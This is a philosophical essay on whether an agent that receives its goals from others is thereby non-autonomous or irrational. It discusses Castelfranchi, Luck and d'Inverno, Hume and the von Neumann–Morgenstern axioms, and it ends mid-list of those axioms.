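# Goal Autonomy and Rationality: Is an Agent Whose Goals Come from Outside Irrational?

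## The claim and the terms it uses

Goal autonomy is an agent's capacity to choose which goals to pursue by its own standards. Many agents seem to have little of it. A soldier under orders and a warehouse robot, for example, both pursue goals that somebody else picked. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this alone makes an agent defective, both as an agent and as a rational agent, however well it pursues those goals.

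In *Rationality, Autonomy and Coordination* (2002), Bonifacio, Bouquet and colleagues wrote that an agent without goal autonomy is "not autonomous at all and, moreover, potentially irrational". The four researchers worked at the University of Trento and published the paper in the proceedings of a September 2002 workshop in Madrid on societies of artificial agents. They built on the distinction between autonomy over means and autonomy over motives that the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). They meant their claim to apply generally, and in a footnote they decline to separate human from artificial agents. The outside source of a goal could be a designer, another person or even a "metaphysical entity".

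The university's record of the version published in 2003 lists only one citation in Scopus and four in OpenAlex. But the paper's central statement combines, in one line, ideas that have circulated much more widely.

### Three claims in one statement

The conclusion of the paper contains three claims, and each needs its own defence.

- **Claim A:** an agent without goal autonomy has no autonomy.
- **Claim B:** such an agent may be irrational.
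- **Claim C:** to be rational, an agent must at some stage form preferences of its own.

Claim A is partly about how to use the word "autonomous", which many computer scientists use more loosely. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gives a widely used list of the defining features of an agent, which includes working without direct human intervention, responding to its surroundings and taking the initiative. An agent can have all of these features while somebody else supplies its goals. *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* contrasts this weak view, on which autonomy is independence and comes in degrees, with a strong view, on which an autonomous agent generates its own goals.

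Castelfranchi's own position is less clear than the 2002 paper suggests. In his contribution to *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012, edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin), he treats autonomy as a relation: an agent is autonomous from someone, with respect to something. It might be autonomous from its user in planning but have no freedom over what it may do. He calls goal autonomy a "very crucial" dimension. But if autonomy has several dimensions, an agent without goal autonomy can still have the others, so "not at all" looks too strong.

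In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) defend a view close to claim A. They deny that current AI systems have genuine autonomy, partly because those systems operate within pre-programmed objectives. Their subject is agency and moral status, and someone could accept their argument and still think such a system perfectly rational. This is one reason to keep A separate from B.

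The meaning of claim B depends on the word "potentially". If it means only that some agents without goal autonomy are irrational, the claim is true but uninteresting, since some agents with goal autonomy are irrational too. B is interesting only if it means that the lack of goal autonomy helps to explain the irrationality. Bonifacio and colleagues argue, following Castelfranchi, that pursuing another's interest against one's own is irrational. That reason applies only where the two interests conflict, so it supports a narrower claim than B as worded.

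Claim C is the strongest. The paper states that an agent, at a certain stage of its life, "in order to be rational, needs to become autonomous", and supports this with an economic model in which past investments give an agent reason to revise its preferences. C does not follow from B, because even if serving outside goals exposes an agent to irrationality, forming its own preferences might not be the only way to avoid it. Its principal, the person or body it acts for, could give it better goals.

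### A delivery robot

Suppose a depot sends a parcel-delivery robot an address across town, and the robot works out how to get there. Its map and its record that the bridge is open are beliefs, which represent how things are. Its goal represents how things are to be, in this case with the parcel at 12 Mill Lane. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) gives a minimal definition of an agent as a thing with one or more goals. Richer definitions add beliefs and the ability to act on them.

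Having a goal is different from pursuing it. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, says that an agent can have a goal and just hope for the result, or leave it to someone else. The agent forms an intention later, once it has chosen the goal and settled on a plan. On his account, an intention has two layers, an action and the result it is meant to bring about. The robot intends to cross the bridge and turn left so that the parcel will be at number 12.

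A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Crossing the bridge is a means to delivery. Delivery is a final goal for this robot because it serves no further goal of the robot's. For the depot, the same delivery is a means to getting paid. A goal can therefore be final for the agent that pursues it and instrumental for the one that assigned it.

The robot has executive autonomy, which means that it chooses how to achieve a goal but someone else sets the goal or the standard for choosing it. The textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* divides practical reasoning into deliberation, which is deciding what state of affairs to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to achieve it. In these terms, the depot does the deliberation and leaves the means-ends reasoning to the robot.

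A robot can pick its own destinations without having goal autonomy. Suppose the depot sends forty addresses and a formula that scores them by urgency and distance, and leaves the robot to choose which to serve. Bonifacio and colleagues would count this as executive autonomy, because the agent selects goals but has no control over the criteria of selection. To have goal autonomy, the robot would need some control over the scoring formula, or over whatever it used to judge the formula.

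Luck and d'Inverno set a weaker standard for autonomy. They describe a robot on a car assembly line with three motivations: achievement (fitting tyres), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation. They use "motivation" to mean a standing source of goals that doesn't specify a particular state of the world. Greed, for example, may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. When the robot's battery runs low, it stops fitting tyres and generates the goal of recharging. Luck and d'Inverno count it as autonomous because its goals arise from its own motivations. The robot isn't autonomous by the 2002 standard, because the interest behind its goals presumably came from the engineer who installed those motivations.

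### What makes a goal come from outside

Philosophers call a goal heteronomous if it comes from outside the agent. The disagreement over the tyre robot shows that "outside" is ambiguous, and at least three of its senses matter.

The plainest sense of "from outside" is **origin**: something other than the agent caused it to have the goal. The depot caused the robot's goal, as parents and teachers cause many of a child's. Bonifacio and colleagues use this sense when they require the agent's interest to be its own "endogenous" product. Applied strictly, the test excludes nearly everyone. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* warns that if autonomy meant creating one's desires and values from nothing, no one would have it, and instead requires the capacity to assess them critically. A defender of claim A therefore has to say which outside causes are objectionable.

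A goal can also come from outside in the sense of **authority**, meaning that someone else has the power to change it. If the depot changes the address when the robot is halfway across town, the robot turns round, because the depot still controls its goal. Whoever originated a goal may not be the one who has authority over it. If the depot closes for good and the robot continues its rounds, its goals came from someone else, but nobody now has the power to revise them. Conversely, an employee may think up a project herself but need her manager's permission every month to continue it.

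Castelfranchi describes something close to authority in his account of goal adoption, which means coming to have a goal because another agent has it. In his 2011 slides, the adopter holds the goal "since and until" it is the other's goal. He distinguishes this from goals that a designer writes into a system, which he doesn't count as adopted because there was no choice. A hired courier who accepts an address has adopted a goal, but a robot that merely receives one may not have.

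The remaining sense is **lack of endorsement**. An agent endorses a motive when it reflects on the motive and accepts it as its own. An addict's craving arises in his own body and nobody else has authority over it, yet he may regard it as foreign to him. A nurse may have taken her vocation entirely from her mother and still embrace it after thinking about it. Accounts of autonomy built on such higher-order attitudes go back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). The delivery robot fits this sense awkwardly, because it does not reject its goal but, if it cannot reflect on goals, does not accept it either.

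An argument about outside goals can go wrong by changing what "outside" means partway through. If a designer caused a goal, it does not follow that the designer still controls it or that the agent would disown it on reflection.

### What makes an agent rational

Like "outside", "rational" has no settled meaning. The least controversial standard is instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. *Rational Powers in Action II* notes that Kant called this principle the hypothetical imperative. The philosopher Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for him to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps towards quitting. The robot meets this standard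 if it drives towards Mill Lane by a road it believes to be open.

Coherence is how well an agent's attitudes fit together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Preferences can clash in the same way. A robot that prefers the bridge to the tunnel, the tunnel to the ring road and the ring road to the bridge has no best route, because whichever it picks, it prefers another. Coherence overlaps with the standard of taking the means to one's ends. In an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Darwall treats failing to take those means as a kind of incoherence, without implying that the agent had good reason to pursue the end.

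The third standard is the soundness of the ends. If the depot tells the robot to drop every parcel in the river, and the robot finds the quickest way to the water, its means fit its end and its attitudes may be consistent, so whatever is wrong lies in the end. Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, observes that when the means to an end would be "wicked or crazy", one ought not to take them. Philosophers disagree about whether a person with such an end is irrational, or only bad or unfortunate. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, it was once common to hold that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, and the usual attribution of this view to Hume may be a mistake.

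Claim B means something different under each standard. A delivery robot that efficiently reaches every assigned address and has consistent preferences shows no sign of irrationality under the first two standards. Someone who still calls it irrational must either show that the deliveries frustrate a second goal of the robot's own or argue that an end is unsound when the agent had no part in choosing it.

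An agent may also be arational, meaning that rational standards don't apply to it, whereas an irrational agent is subject to those standards and fails them. Luck and d'Inverno count a coffee cup as an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's purpose, though they deny that the cup actually has a goal. Nobody would call a leaking cup irrational, even though it is a bad cup, because it has no beliefs or preferences that could fail to cohere. If a delivery robot is more like the cup than like a courier, claim B is false of it, but so is the claim that it is rational.

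### Whether the two properties can come apart

Setting arational things aside, goal autonomy and rationality allow four combinations.

| | Rational | Irrational |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses its own goals** | A self-employed courier picks her customers and plans routes that reach them | A smoker resolves to quit and keeps buying cigarettes |
| **Has its goals from others** | An agent takes the depot's address and drives there by the best road | An agent takes the depot's address and heads for a bridge it believes closed |

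Goal autonomy and rationality are separable if an agent can choose its own goals and be irrational, and an agent can get its goals from others and be rational. One possible example of each is enough, however rare. If the first kind of agent were impossible, goal autonomy would guarantee rationality. If the second kind were impossible, rationality would require goal autonomy. Claim B does not imply this requirement, since an agent that is only "potentially" irrational may also be rational. Claim C does, at least from the stage of life at which it requires the agent to form its own preferences.

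The smoker is a fairly easy case, though some theories of autonomy would deny that he governs himself while he gives in. A clean example of the rational servant is harder to find. A hired courier follows the depot's instructions, but she probably took the job for her own reasons, so her goal autonomy may be intact. The robot has no such reasons, but it may be arational because it lacks them. A clean example needs an agent that has real beliefs and goals, is subject to rational standards, and has no say over the criteria that fix its goals.

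There are four main positions on these cases. The argument from agent theory, which starts from Castelfranchi, is that an autonomous agent adopts another's goal only for the sake of some goal of its own, and that serving another against one's own interest is irrational. On the instrumental view, rationality concerns how an agent pursues its goals, wherever they came from, so there is nothing unusual about a rational servant. Kantians reply that reason itself requires ends that the agent sets for itself. On the endorsement view, a goal that began with someone else becomes the agent's own, and so compatible with autonomy, if the agent accepts it on reflection.

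## The argument from agent theory: adopt another's goal only for the sake of your own

Castelfranchi came to the subject of autonomy through a puzzle about cooperation. Agents need one another's help, and to get it they have to induce others to take on new goals. In his 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi calls it a "prodigy" that a system regulated by its own goals can import a goal from outside and put its body, skills and resources at somebody else's disposal. He wanted to explain how an agent could do this and still govern itself, and his answer was that it should take on another's goal only for the sake of a goal it already has.

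### Two filters against influence

An agent can be autonomous from its physical surroundings and from other agents. The surroundings are the easier case. As Castelfranchi explains in the lecture, a stimulus doesn't set off behaviour by itself. The agent compares what it perceives with what it wants and acts only if the two differ. A courier who notices rain clouds speeds up if she wants to keep her parcels dry, and otherwise carries on.

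Other agents are harder to resist, because they can work on the agent's mind deliberately. In the 1995 paper, Castelfranchi therefore describes a "double filter" that gives an agent control over both its beliefs and its goals. Control over beliefs depends on relevance, credibility and what he calls introspective competence. The agent also has some protection because nobody can change another's beliefs with promises or threats, a principle he calls Pascal's law. If the depot offers a courier fifty pounds to believe the bridge is open, she may say she believes it, but the money is not evidence that the bridge is open.

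Money can change an agent's goals, so they need a different kind of protection. Castelfranchi names two safeguards, "self-interested goal adoption" and "indirect influencing". Self-interested adoption means that the courier accepts an address only because doing so gets her something, such as her fee. Indirect influencing seems to mean that others can change her goals only by changing her beliefs. The dispatcher can tell her that the job pays well, that the customer is ill, or that he will sack her if she refuses. In each case her new goal rests on a belief that she could have rejected. He can't put the goal into her directly, as the depot does with the delivery robot when it types in an address.

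This arrangement protects the agent's goals only if its beliefs are protected too. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog summary of Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi's 1995 book *Cognitive and Social Action*, describes how one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that suits the influencer but is not in the adopter's interest. Somebody who controls what the courier believes therefore controls much of what she wants. Castelfranchi's 2012 commentary, in the collection by Duch and colleagues, calls "autonomy in believing" another crucial dimension of autonomy. An agent has it if it has its own sources of information and can resist false suggestions.

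Goals can also change without a change in beliefs. In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi says that the weight of a goal often doesn't depend on reasons, since bodily needs and emotions can alter it directly. For example, if a dispatcher keeps a courier waiting until the courier is very hungry, the delay strengthens the courier's wish for lunch without persuading her of anything. But in discussing how one agent influences another, Castelfranchi explicitly sets feelings aside. The rule that others may influence an agent's goals only through its beliefs is therefore better understood as a design for a well-protected agent than as a description of people.

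The 1995 paper ends by arguing that an agent's relations of dependence and power with others should limit its autonomy. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) adds that acting within a group reduces an agent's autonomy in some respects but can also supply powers and resources that increase it. For example, a courier who joins a firm has to follow its rota but can use its vans.

### The definition and the courier

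Conte, Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum turned self-interested adoption into a definition in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998). An agent is goal-autonomous if and only if it believes every new goal it adopts to be instrumental to some goal it already has. They combine this with a rule for generating goals, which in simplified notation is:

Goal(x, q) ∧ Bel(x, Instr(p, q)) → Goal(x, p)

In this formula, x is an agent, and p and q are states of affairs. If x has the goal q and believes that bringing about p is a means to q, then x comes to have the goal p.

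Suppose Ana, a courier, has the goal of paying her rent. The dispatcher tells her he wants a parcel taken to 12 Mill Lane. So far she has only learned a fact about the dispatcher, so the rule gives her no new goal. He then mentions that the job pays forty pounds. She now believes that delivering the parcel is a means to paying her rent, so both conditions of the rule hold and she acquires the goal of delivering it. If she also believes that the way to Mill Lane is over the bridge, the rule applies again and she acquires the goal of crossing the bridge.

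The goals this rule generates are only candidates, so having many of them is less absurd than it may seem. If Ana believes that robbing a bank would also pay the rent, she acquires the goal of robbing a bank, but she still has to compare the benefits and drawbacks of her candidate goals before she forms an intention.

It matters that Ana's goal continues to depend on her beliefs. Castelfranchi's formula for goal adoption in the lecture captures this with a "relativised" goal, written R-Goal:

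Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

That is, x has the goal p because, and only as long as, x believes that y has it. Ana's goal depends on her beliefs that the dispatcher wants the parcel delivered and that delivery will pay. If the customer cancels the order, or if Ana learns that the firm is bankrupt, she no longer has a reason to go to Mill Lane. The delivery robot's goal doesn't depend on such beliefs, so the robot will keep driving until it arrives or somebody enters a new address.

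Under the 1998 definition, an agent can obey orders and still be goal-autonomous. Castelfranchi lists orders and norms among the sources of adopted goals, provided the agent can violate them and has some motive for complying. A soldier who obeys in order to stay out of prison meets this condition, so he is goal-autonomous with respect to his orders even though he would rather be at home. The definition therefore excludes far fewer agents than the word "autonomy" might suggest. It excludes agents that take on goals without any reason of their own, and most people who serve others have some reason.

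### From serving others to being irrational

The 1995 abstract warns that some current assumptions about rational interacting agents could limit their autonomy, which is nearly the opposite of charging servile agents with irrationality. That charge appears in Bonifacio and colleagues, who say Castelfranchi pointed out that an agent with only executive autonomy may be a slave to an external utility function, a formula somebody else has supplied for scoring outcomes, as well as irrational in serving another's interest against its own.

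Bonifacio and colleagues give this reasoning in a single parenthesis. A full version needs four premises:

1. An agent without goal autonomy pursues goals that serve someone else's interest.
2. The agent also has an interest of its own, and the two interests can conflict.
3. When they conflict, the agent goes on serving the other's interest, because it has no power to reject the goal.
4. It is irrational to serve another's interest when it conflicts with one's own.

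It follows that an agent without goal autonomy is potentially irrational. The 2002 paper doesn't state the third premise, but the argument depends on it. Anyone's interests can conflict with anyone else's, and an agent that could drop the goal when they did would be at no special risk of irrationality. If the premise is true, the lack of goal autonomy helps to explain the irrationality, as claim B requires.

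Many people will reject the fourth premise because it makes every real sacrifice irrational. Whether the premise is true is a large question, but the argument has problems even if we accept it.

The trouble comes from the second premise. Castelfranchi distinguishes two ways in which goals can conflict. They may contradict each other, as when the depot wants the robot to be in Mill Lane at noon and the robot wants to be in the garage at noon. Or they may need the same limited resource, as when the battery has enough charge to make a delivery or to keep a safe reserve, but not both. Either kind of conflict requires the agent to want something besides what it was told to want. A robot whose only goal is the assigned address has no interest that could conflict with the depot's, so the argument doesn't apply to it. If the robot also has its own interest in keeping its battery charged, conflict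 becomes possible, but the robot is no longer wholly heteronomous, since it aims at something other than the depot's purposes. It seems, then, that a purely heteronomous agent can't be irrational in the way described.

Bonifacio and colleagues could reply that they never needed an agent without interests. An agent may have interests of its own but no power to act on them. The comparison with slavery suggests this, since a slave has interests like anyone else's but another person decides what she does.

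I think this is the right reply for them to make, but it changes which agents are at risk. A slave who obeys to avoid a beating serves her own interest in not being beaten. Her situation is terrible, but her obedience may be entirely reasonable, and she even qualifies as goal-autonomous under the 1998 definition.

 

A servant would be irrational only if it obeyed without any such reason. Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot a strong preference for keeping its battery above ten per cent, but installs a switch that lets the depot's orders bypass that preference. The depot orders one more delivery. The robot ranks recharging higher, but it sets off anyway and runs out of power on the bridge. All the premises hold in this case, and the charge of irrationality has some force, because the robot acts against its own ranking.

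Even here, someone could doubt that the robot's reasoning is at fault. In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) describe an extreme case in which Anne incapacitates Bill and puts him by the door to keep out the draught. Bill now serves Anne's goal and gets nothing from it, but nobody would call him irrational, since he isn't reasoning at all. If the switch bypasses the robot's decision process, the robot is like Bill. If that process produces the journey despite the robot's ranking, the robot is more like a weak-willed person. The fault is then a mismatch between preference and action, which a craving or a loose wire could also cause without any master.

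One could also defend the second premise by saying that an agent can have interests that are not among its goals. *Bounded autonomy* reports that, for Conte and Castelfranchi, an agent can hold false beliefs about its interests and overlook some of its objective ones. On this view, even the robot with a single assigned goal has an interest in a charged battery, whether or not it represents that interest, because a flat battery would stop it from delivering.

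This defence has two problems. First, acting against an interest one doesn't know about isn't irrational. A courier whose van has a cracked exhaust pipe may be harming herself every day, but if she has no way of knowing about the crack, her reasoning is sound. The second problem applies only to Bonifacio and colleagues. They require an agent's interest to be its own product, but the robot's interest in its battery derives entirely from the goal the depot gave it. A stricter test for what counts as an agent's own interest supports claim A by leaving more agents without autonomy, but it weakens claim B because fewer agents then have an interest of their own that serving others could go against.

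Goal autonomy also does little to protect an agent from being used. Suppose the dispatcher falsely promises Ana a permanent job if she works for a month without pay. She believes each delivery is a means to the job, so every goal she adopts passes the 1998 test. Yet she ends the month poorer, and the dispatcher has had free labour. If "potentially irrational" meant only that an agent might end up serving someone else to its own detriment, Ana would be potentially irrational too.

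### The perfect servant and the altruist

The 1998 definition has difficulties of its own. Suppose a manufacturer builds an artificial courier whose only standing goal is that the depot should get whatever it wants. The depot wants a parcel taken to Mill Lane. The courier believes that taking it there will help the depot get what it wants, so the rule gives it the goal of doing so. The same happens with any other order, including an order to drive into the river. The courier believes every new goal it adopts is instrumental to a goal it already has, so it is goal-autonomous by this definition, although it is about as servile as an agent could be.

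Defenders of the definition can point out that the servile courier has some independence. It can ignore orders from anyone but the depot. It can even refuse the depot's order if it believes that obeying would defeat something the depot wants more, for example if the dispatcher has misread the map and doesn't know that the road ends in the river. The simple delivery robot can do neither, because it goes wherever the last person to use the keypad sent it. Castelfranchi thinks that an agent is always autonomous from someone in particular, so he could say that the servile courier is autonomous from everybody except the depot. The 1998 definition would then need an added clause specifying whose influence is in question.

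A more demanding reply restricts which standing goals count. In his 2012 commentary, Castelfranchi describes a goal-autonomous system as self-interested and guided by "its own internal motives", not just programmed from outside. The servile courier presumably doesn't fit this description, because the manufacturer installed its only motive. But if so, the 1998 definition is incomplete without an account of which motives are an agent's own.

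The definition seems too strict in the case of altruism, as well as too generous in the case of the servile courier. In the lecture, Castelfranchi distinguishes several reasons for adopting another's goal. One is exchange, in which each party adopts the other's goal to get something back. He quotes Adam Smith on the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who provide dinner out of regard for their own interest. Another is cooperation, in which the parties depend on each other for the same goal. He also allows that adoption can be altruistic, though only "rarely", and is then not a means to any "higher personal (non-adoptive)" advantage.

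Suppose Ana, on her day off, sees an old man struggling with a heavy box and carries it home for him, simply because he wants it there. If her goal serves no further goal of hers, she isn't goal-autonomous by the 1998 definition. Claim A would then imply that she isn't autonomous at all. This is hard to believe, since carrying the box may be the freest thing she does all week.

The lecture's wording suggests an answer, because Castelfranchi says only that altruistic adoption serves no *personal* advantage. It may still serve another kind of goal. One of his diagrams has four layers. From bottom to top, they are the intention to perform an action, the adopted goal that the box be at the man's house, the goal that the man obtain what he wants, and a motive, which may be "selfish or other-regarding". Ana might have a long-standing wish that the people around her be all right, and carrying the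 box would be a means to that. Her adoption would then be altruistic and also pass the 1998 test. Castelfranchi says explicitly that a self-motivated agent need not be selfish.

The answer is good, but it makes the test very easy to pass. Whatever goal an agent adopts, an observer can credit the agent with some wider goal that the new one serves. For the definition to exclude anything, we need independent evidence that the agent already had the wider goal. In Ana's case, the evidence might be that she usually helps in such situations and feels bad when she can't.

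Some new goals don't serve an older goal. Castelfranchi accepts that people acquire new final goals, sometimes because a means has turned into an end. Luck and d'Inverno quote the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, who thought this could happen when an agent loses information about its reasons. A courier who began delivering on time for a bonus may forget the bonus and come to care about punctuality for its own sake. It would be strange to call her less autonomous as a result. The definition should therefore cover only goals that an agent adopts from others, and new final goals of this kind need a separate account.

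The replies about the servile courier and about Ana conflict. Both agents pass the test if a standing goal can be for somebody else's good, and both fail if it has to be for the agent's own advantage. Their standing goals may even have the same content, that another party should get what it wants. The difference between them must therefore be something else, perhaps how each came to have its standing goal, who has the power to change it, or whether the agent would accept it on reflection, which is the test that endorsement theorists use.

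### Where the first goal comes from

An account based on how an agent got its standing goal runs into a regress. If an agent may adopt a goal only as a means to a goal it already has, it must have had some goal before it adopted any. If it had adopted that one too, it would have needed a still earlier one. The 1998 definition avoids outright contradiction because it covers only new goals, but it doesn't explain the agent's original goals. This gap matters because Castelfranchi himself holds that means get their value from their ends, so whatever is wrong with the original goals will affect the goals adopted to serve them.

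Luck and d'Inverno faced a similar regress between agents, because they count even a cup as an agent while it serves somebody's goal. If the cup's user got her goal from someone else, who got it from someone else, and so on without end, nobody would have originated it. They conclude that some agents must generate their own goals, and that these agents do so from motivations. A motivation, such as hunger or greed, is "non-derivative", which means that the agent doesn't have it for the sake of anything further. Motivations stop both regresses because they come neither from a prior goal nor from another agent.

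Their 1995 paper left open how motivations produce goals. In the 1998 paper, Luck and d'Inverno filled this gap with a formal model. Each motivation has a strength, which may change over time. Hunger, for instance, grows while an agent goes without food and falls when it eats. The agent also has a store of known goals. For any set of goals in the store, a function gives a number that measures how much achieving them would do for the agent's motivations, in view of the goals it has already. The agent adds to its goals a set, gs, that does at least as well as every alternative set, os:

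satisfy(gs) ≥ satisfy(os)

The agent drops goals by a similar calculation, when abandoning them would do the most for its motivations.

An autonomous agent uses the same comparison to decide whether to adopt another's goal. Suppose a robot can do only one thing at a time. Making its own delivery would score 5, recharging 2, and helping a neighbouring robot lift a crate 3. If the neighbour asks for help, the robot refuses and makes its delivery. If the neighbour offers to take over two of the robot's later deliveries in return, the score for helping might rise to 6, and the robot would agree. If its battery then runs low and the score for recharging rises to 9, it may stop helping before the crate is fully lifted. In a human example from Luck and d'Inverno, Anne persuades Bill to help her move a table. Bill is free to refuse, and even after agreeing he may drop the goal if Anne does something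 that damages his own arrangements.

Agents without motivations, which Luck and d'Inverno call server agents, make no such comparison. Others assign them goals, and adopting those goals is "obligatory". The cup and the delivery robot with its typed address are both server agents in this sense.

This condition is stricter than Conte and colleagues' 1998 definition, which requires only that a new goal serve some existing goal. Luck and d'Inverno require that no available alternative serve the agent's motivations better. They also treat autonomy as absolute, since an agent either has motivations or lacks them, whereas Castelfranchi makes autonomy relative to other agents and to particular goals. But the perfect servant remains a problem, because an agent needs only one motivation to count as autonomous, and that motivation could be devotion to the depot. The agent would then rate every order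 highly and would count as adopting all of them voluntarily.

### Whether built-in motivations are the agent's own

Motivations stop the regress only in the sense that the agent has no further goal behind them, but they still have causes. The tyre-fitting robot's achievement motivation, for example, looks like the factory's goal under another name.

In *Autonomy*, written with Steve Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno say that on their strong view nobody can, by definition, control an autonomous agent from outside. But a designer can choose motivations that constrain and guide the agent's behaviour through "internal imposition", which makes the control "on-board". They present this as a practical advantage, since engineers need some way to direct the agents they build, and they warn that autonomy this strong could be very dangerous in the control of tanks or missiles.

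Moving the control inside the robot changes who has authority over what it does, but its motivations still come from outside. When the robot is about to overheat, the factory manager can't simply order another tyre, because the robot weighs the tyre against its motivation to protect itself and may decide to pause. A server agent would carry on until it broke down. But the engineer selected the robot's motivations just as the depot selected the address, so if a goal is heteronomous because somebody else caused it, the robot's motivations are heteronomous too.

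Here too, the test of origin may exclude human beings as well as robots. In his list of where goals come from, Castelfranchi puts goals due to evolution, goals that engineers design and goals that somebody imposes under one heading, "inborn/given". Anyone who wants to exclude only the robot has to find a relevant difference between evolved goals and designed or imposed ones.

One possible difference is that evolution has no interests. The factory benefits from the robot's motivation to fit tyres, but a courier's hunger wasn't designed to serve anyone's purposes. That may well matter to whether the robot is a slave, since slavery requires a master, but it is much harder to see how it matters to rationality. Two tyre-fitting robots could have the same beliefs, motivations and behaviour even if an engineer built one to sell cars and the other came together by a freak accident in a scrapyard.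 They would reason in the same way at every step, so it is difficult to call one irrational and not the other. Someone could insist that an agent's rationality depends partly on its history, but that claim would need an argument, and Bonifacio and colleagues don't provide one.

Their own objection to designed agents is different. They quote the AI researcher Luc Steels, who held that classical AI systems are automatic but not autonomous, because they can never go beyond what their designer foresaw. Their alternative is an agent that forms new preferences during its life. When its plans fail and it ends up somewhere unexpected, it works out what it would have had to prefer to be satisfied there, and it may then adopt those preferences, which no designer could have predicted.

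But a preference can be unpredictable without the agent having chosen it by its own standards. The agent in their model revises its preferences according to a principle of reuse, which favours whatever makes good use of the abilities it has already put resources into. The agent did not choose this principle. If it had, it would have needed another standard to choose it by, and the regress would begin again.

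## The instrumental view: rationality does not ask where goals come from

The instrumental view holds that an agent's most basic goals don't have to meet any rational standard. If so, the regress ends with those goals, and it makes no difference to the agent's rationality whether evolution, a parent or an engineer supplied them.

Much of agent theory takes the instrumental view for granted. Programmers who use the belief-desire-intention model, a common design for artificial agents, specify in detail how an agent turns desires into intentions but usually treat the desires as given. In *The Geometry of Desire*, Antunes, Nunes and Coelho (2014) object to this because they want agents to have more autonomy. They don't call the existing agents irrational, though, and they hold that nobody can derive an agent's desires from rational principles, on any definition of rationality. The agents they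 propose get new desires by imitating and competing with their neighbours, so the desires still come from outside.

### Hume on reason and the passions

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone can never motivate an action and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. By "passions" he meant desires as well as emotions. A merchant adds up his debts because he wants to pay them, and the total wouldn't move him if he didn't. Reasoning about causes works the same way. Learning that a bridge leads to Mill Lane changes what a courier does only if she wants to get to Mill Lane. Reason therefore directs impulses that it didn't produce. It can't hold an impulse back either, because that would take an opposing impulse, which reason can't supply. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave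 of the passions".

Hume also argued that reason cannot contradict a passion, because a passion, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world and so cannot be false. In this respect, he thought, being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. He allowed that a passion could be called unreasonable only when someone hopes for or fears something that doesn't exist, or chooses means that won't work because he is wrong about causes and effects. Even then, Hume added, it is strictly the judgement that is unreasonable and not the passion.

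Suppose the dispatcher sends Ana to 12 Mill Lane. By Hume's test, her goal is unreasonable if the street has no number 12, and her plan is unreasonable if the bridge she means to cross is closed. Once she learns this, she will stop wanting to cross the bridge, just as Hume would stop longing for a fruit if he learned it tasted bad. Nothing else about the goal, including who gave it to her, could make it unreasonable.

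Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason for him to choose his "total ruin" to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater one. If he is right, it isn't irrational to serve another's interest when it conflicts with one's own, so the fourth premise of the argument from agent theory is false. On his view, a courier who knowingly ruins herself for the depot may be foolish in some other sense, but she has made no error in reasoning.

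Hume also thought that people do not create their basic desires. He described benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children as instincts "originally implanted in our natures". Because these desires are calm, he said, people mistake them for conclusions of reason. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that goal autonomy makes an agent independent of the goals it happens to have. When a person judges her goals by what she takes to be her own rational standards, she may only be judging one implanted desire by another.

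A defender of the instrumental view today needs to revise some of Hume's account. Ana's goal does represent something, the parcel at number 12, though unlike a belief, a goal isn't false when it doesn't match how things are. Hume's list of faults is also incomplete, because both faults involve false beliefs, and the smoker who resolves to quit but keeps buying cigarettes may have none. To count him as irrational, the defender has to add a requirement to take the means to one's ends. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to the view by asking where this requirement gets its authority if reason cannot command anything.

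### Four axioms about preferences

Decision theory states the view more exactly as a set of conditions on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes decision theory as a "minimal account of rationality" that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

The best-known conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theory in 1944. The conditions cover lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with given probabilities, as well as outcomes that are certain. Below, A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ~ B means that it finds them equally good. As the AI researcher Abram Demski lists them, there are four axioms:

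1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. Either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
2. Transitivity: the comparisons line up. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
3. Continuity: some lottery between a worse and a better option is exactly as good as an option in the middle. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p such that B ~ pC + (1 − p)A.
4. Independence: swapping one prize in a lottery for a better one improves the lottery, whatever the other prize is. For any C and any p above zero, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C.

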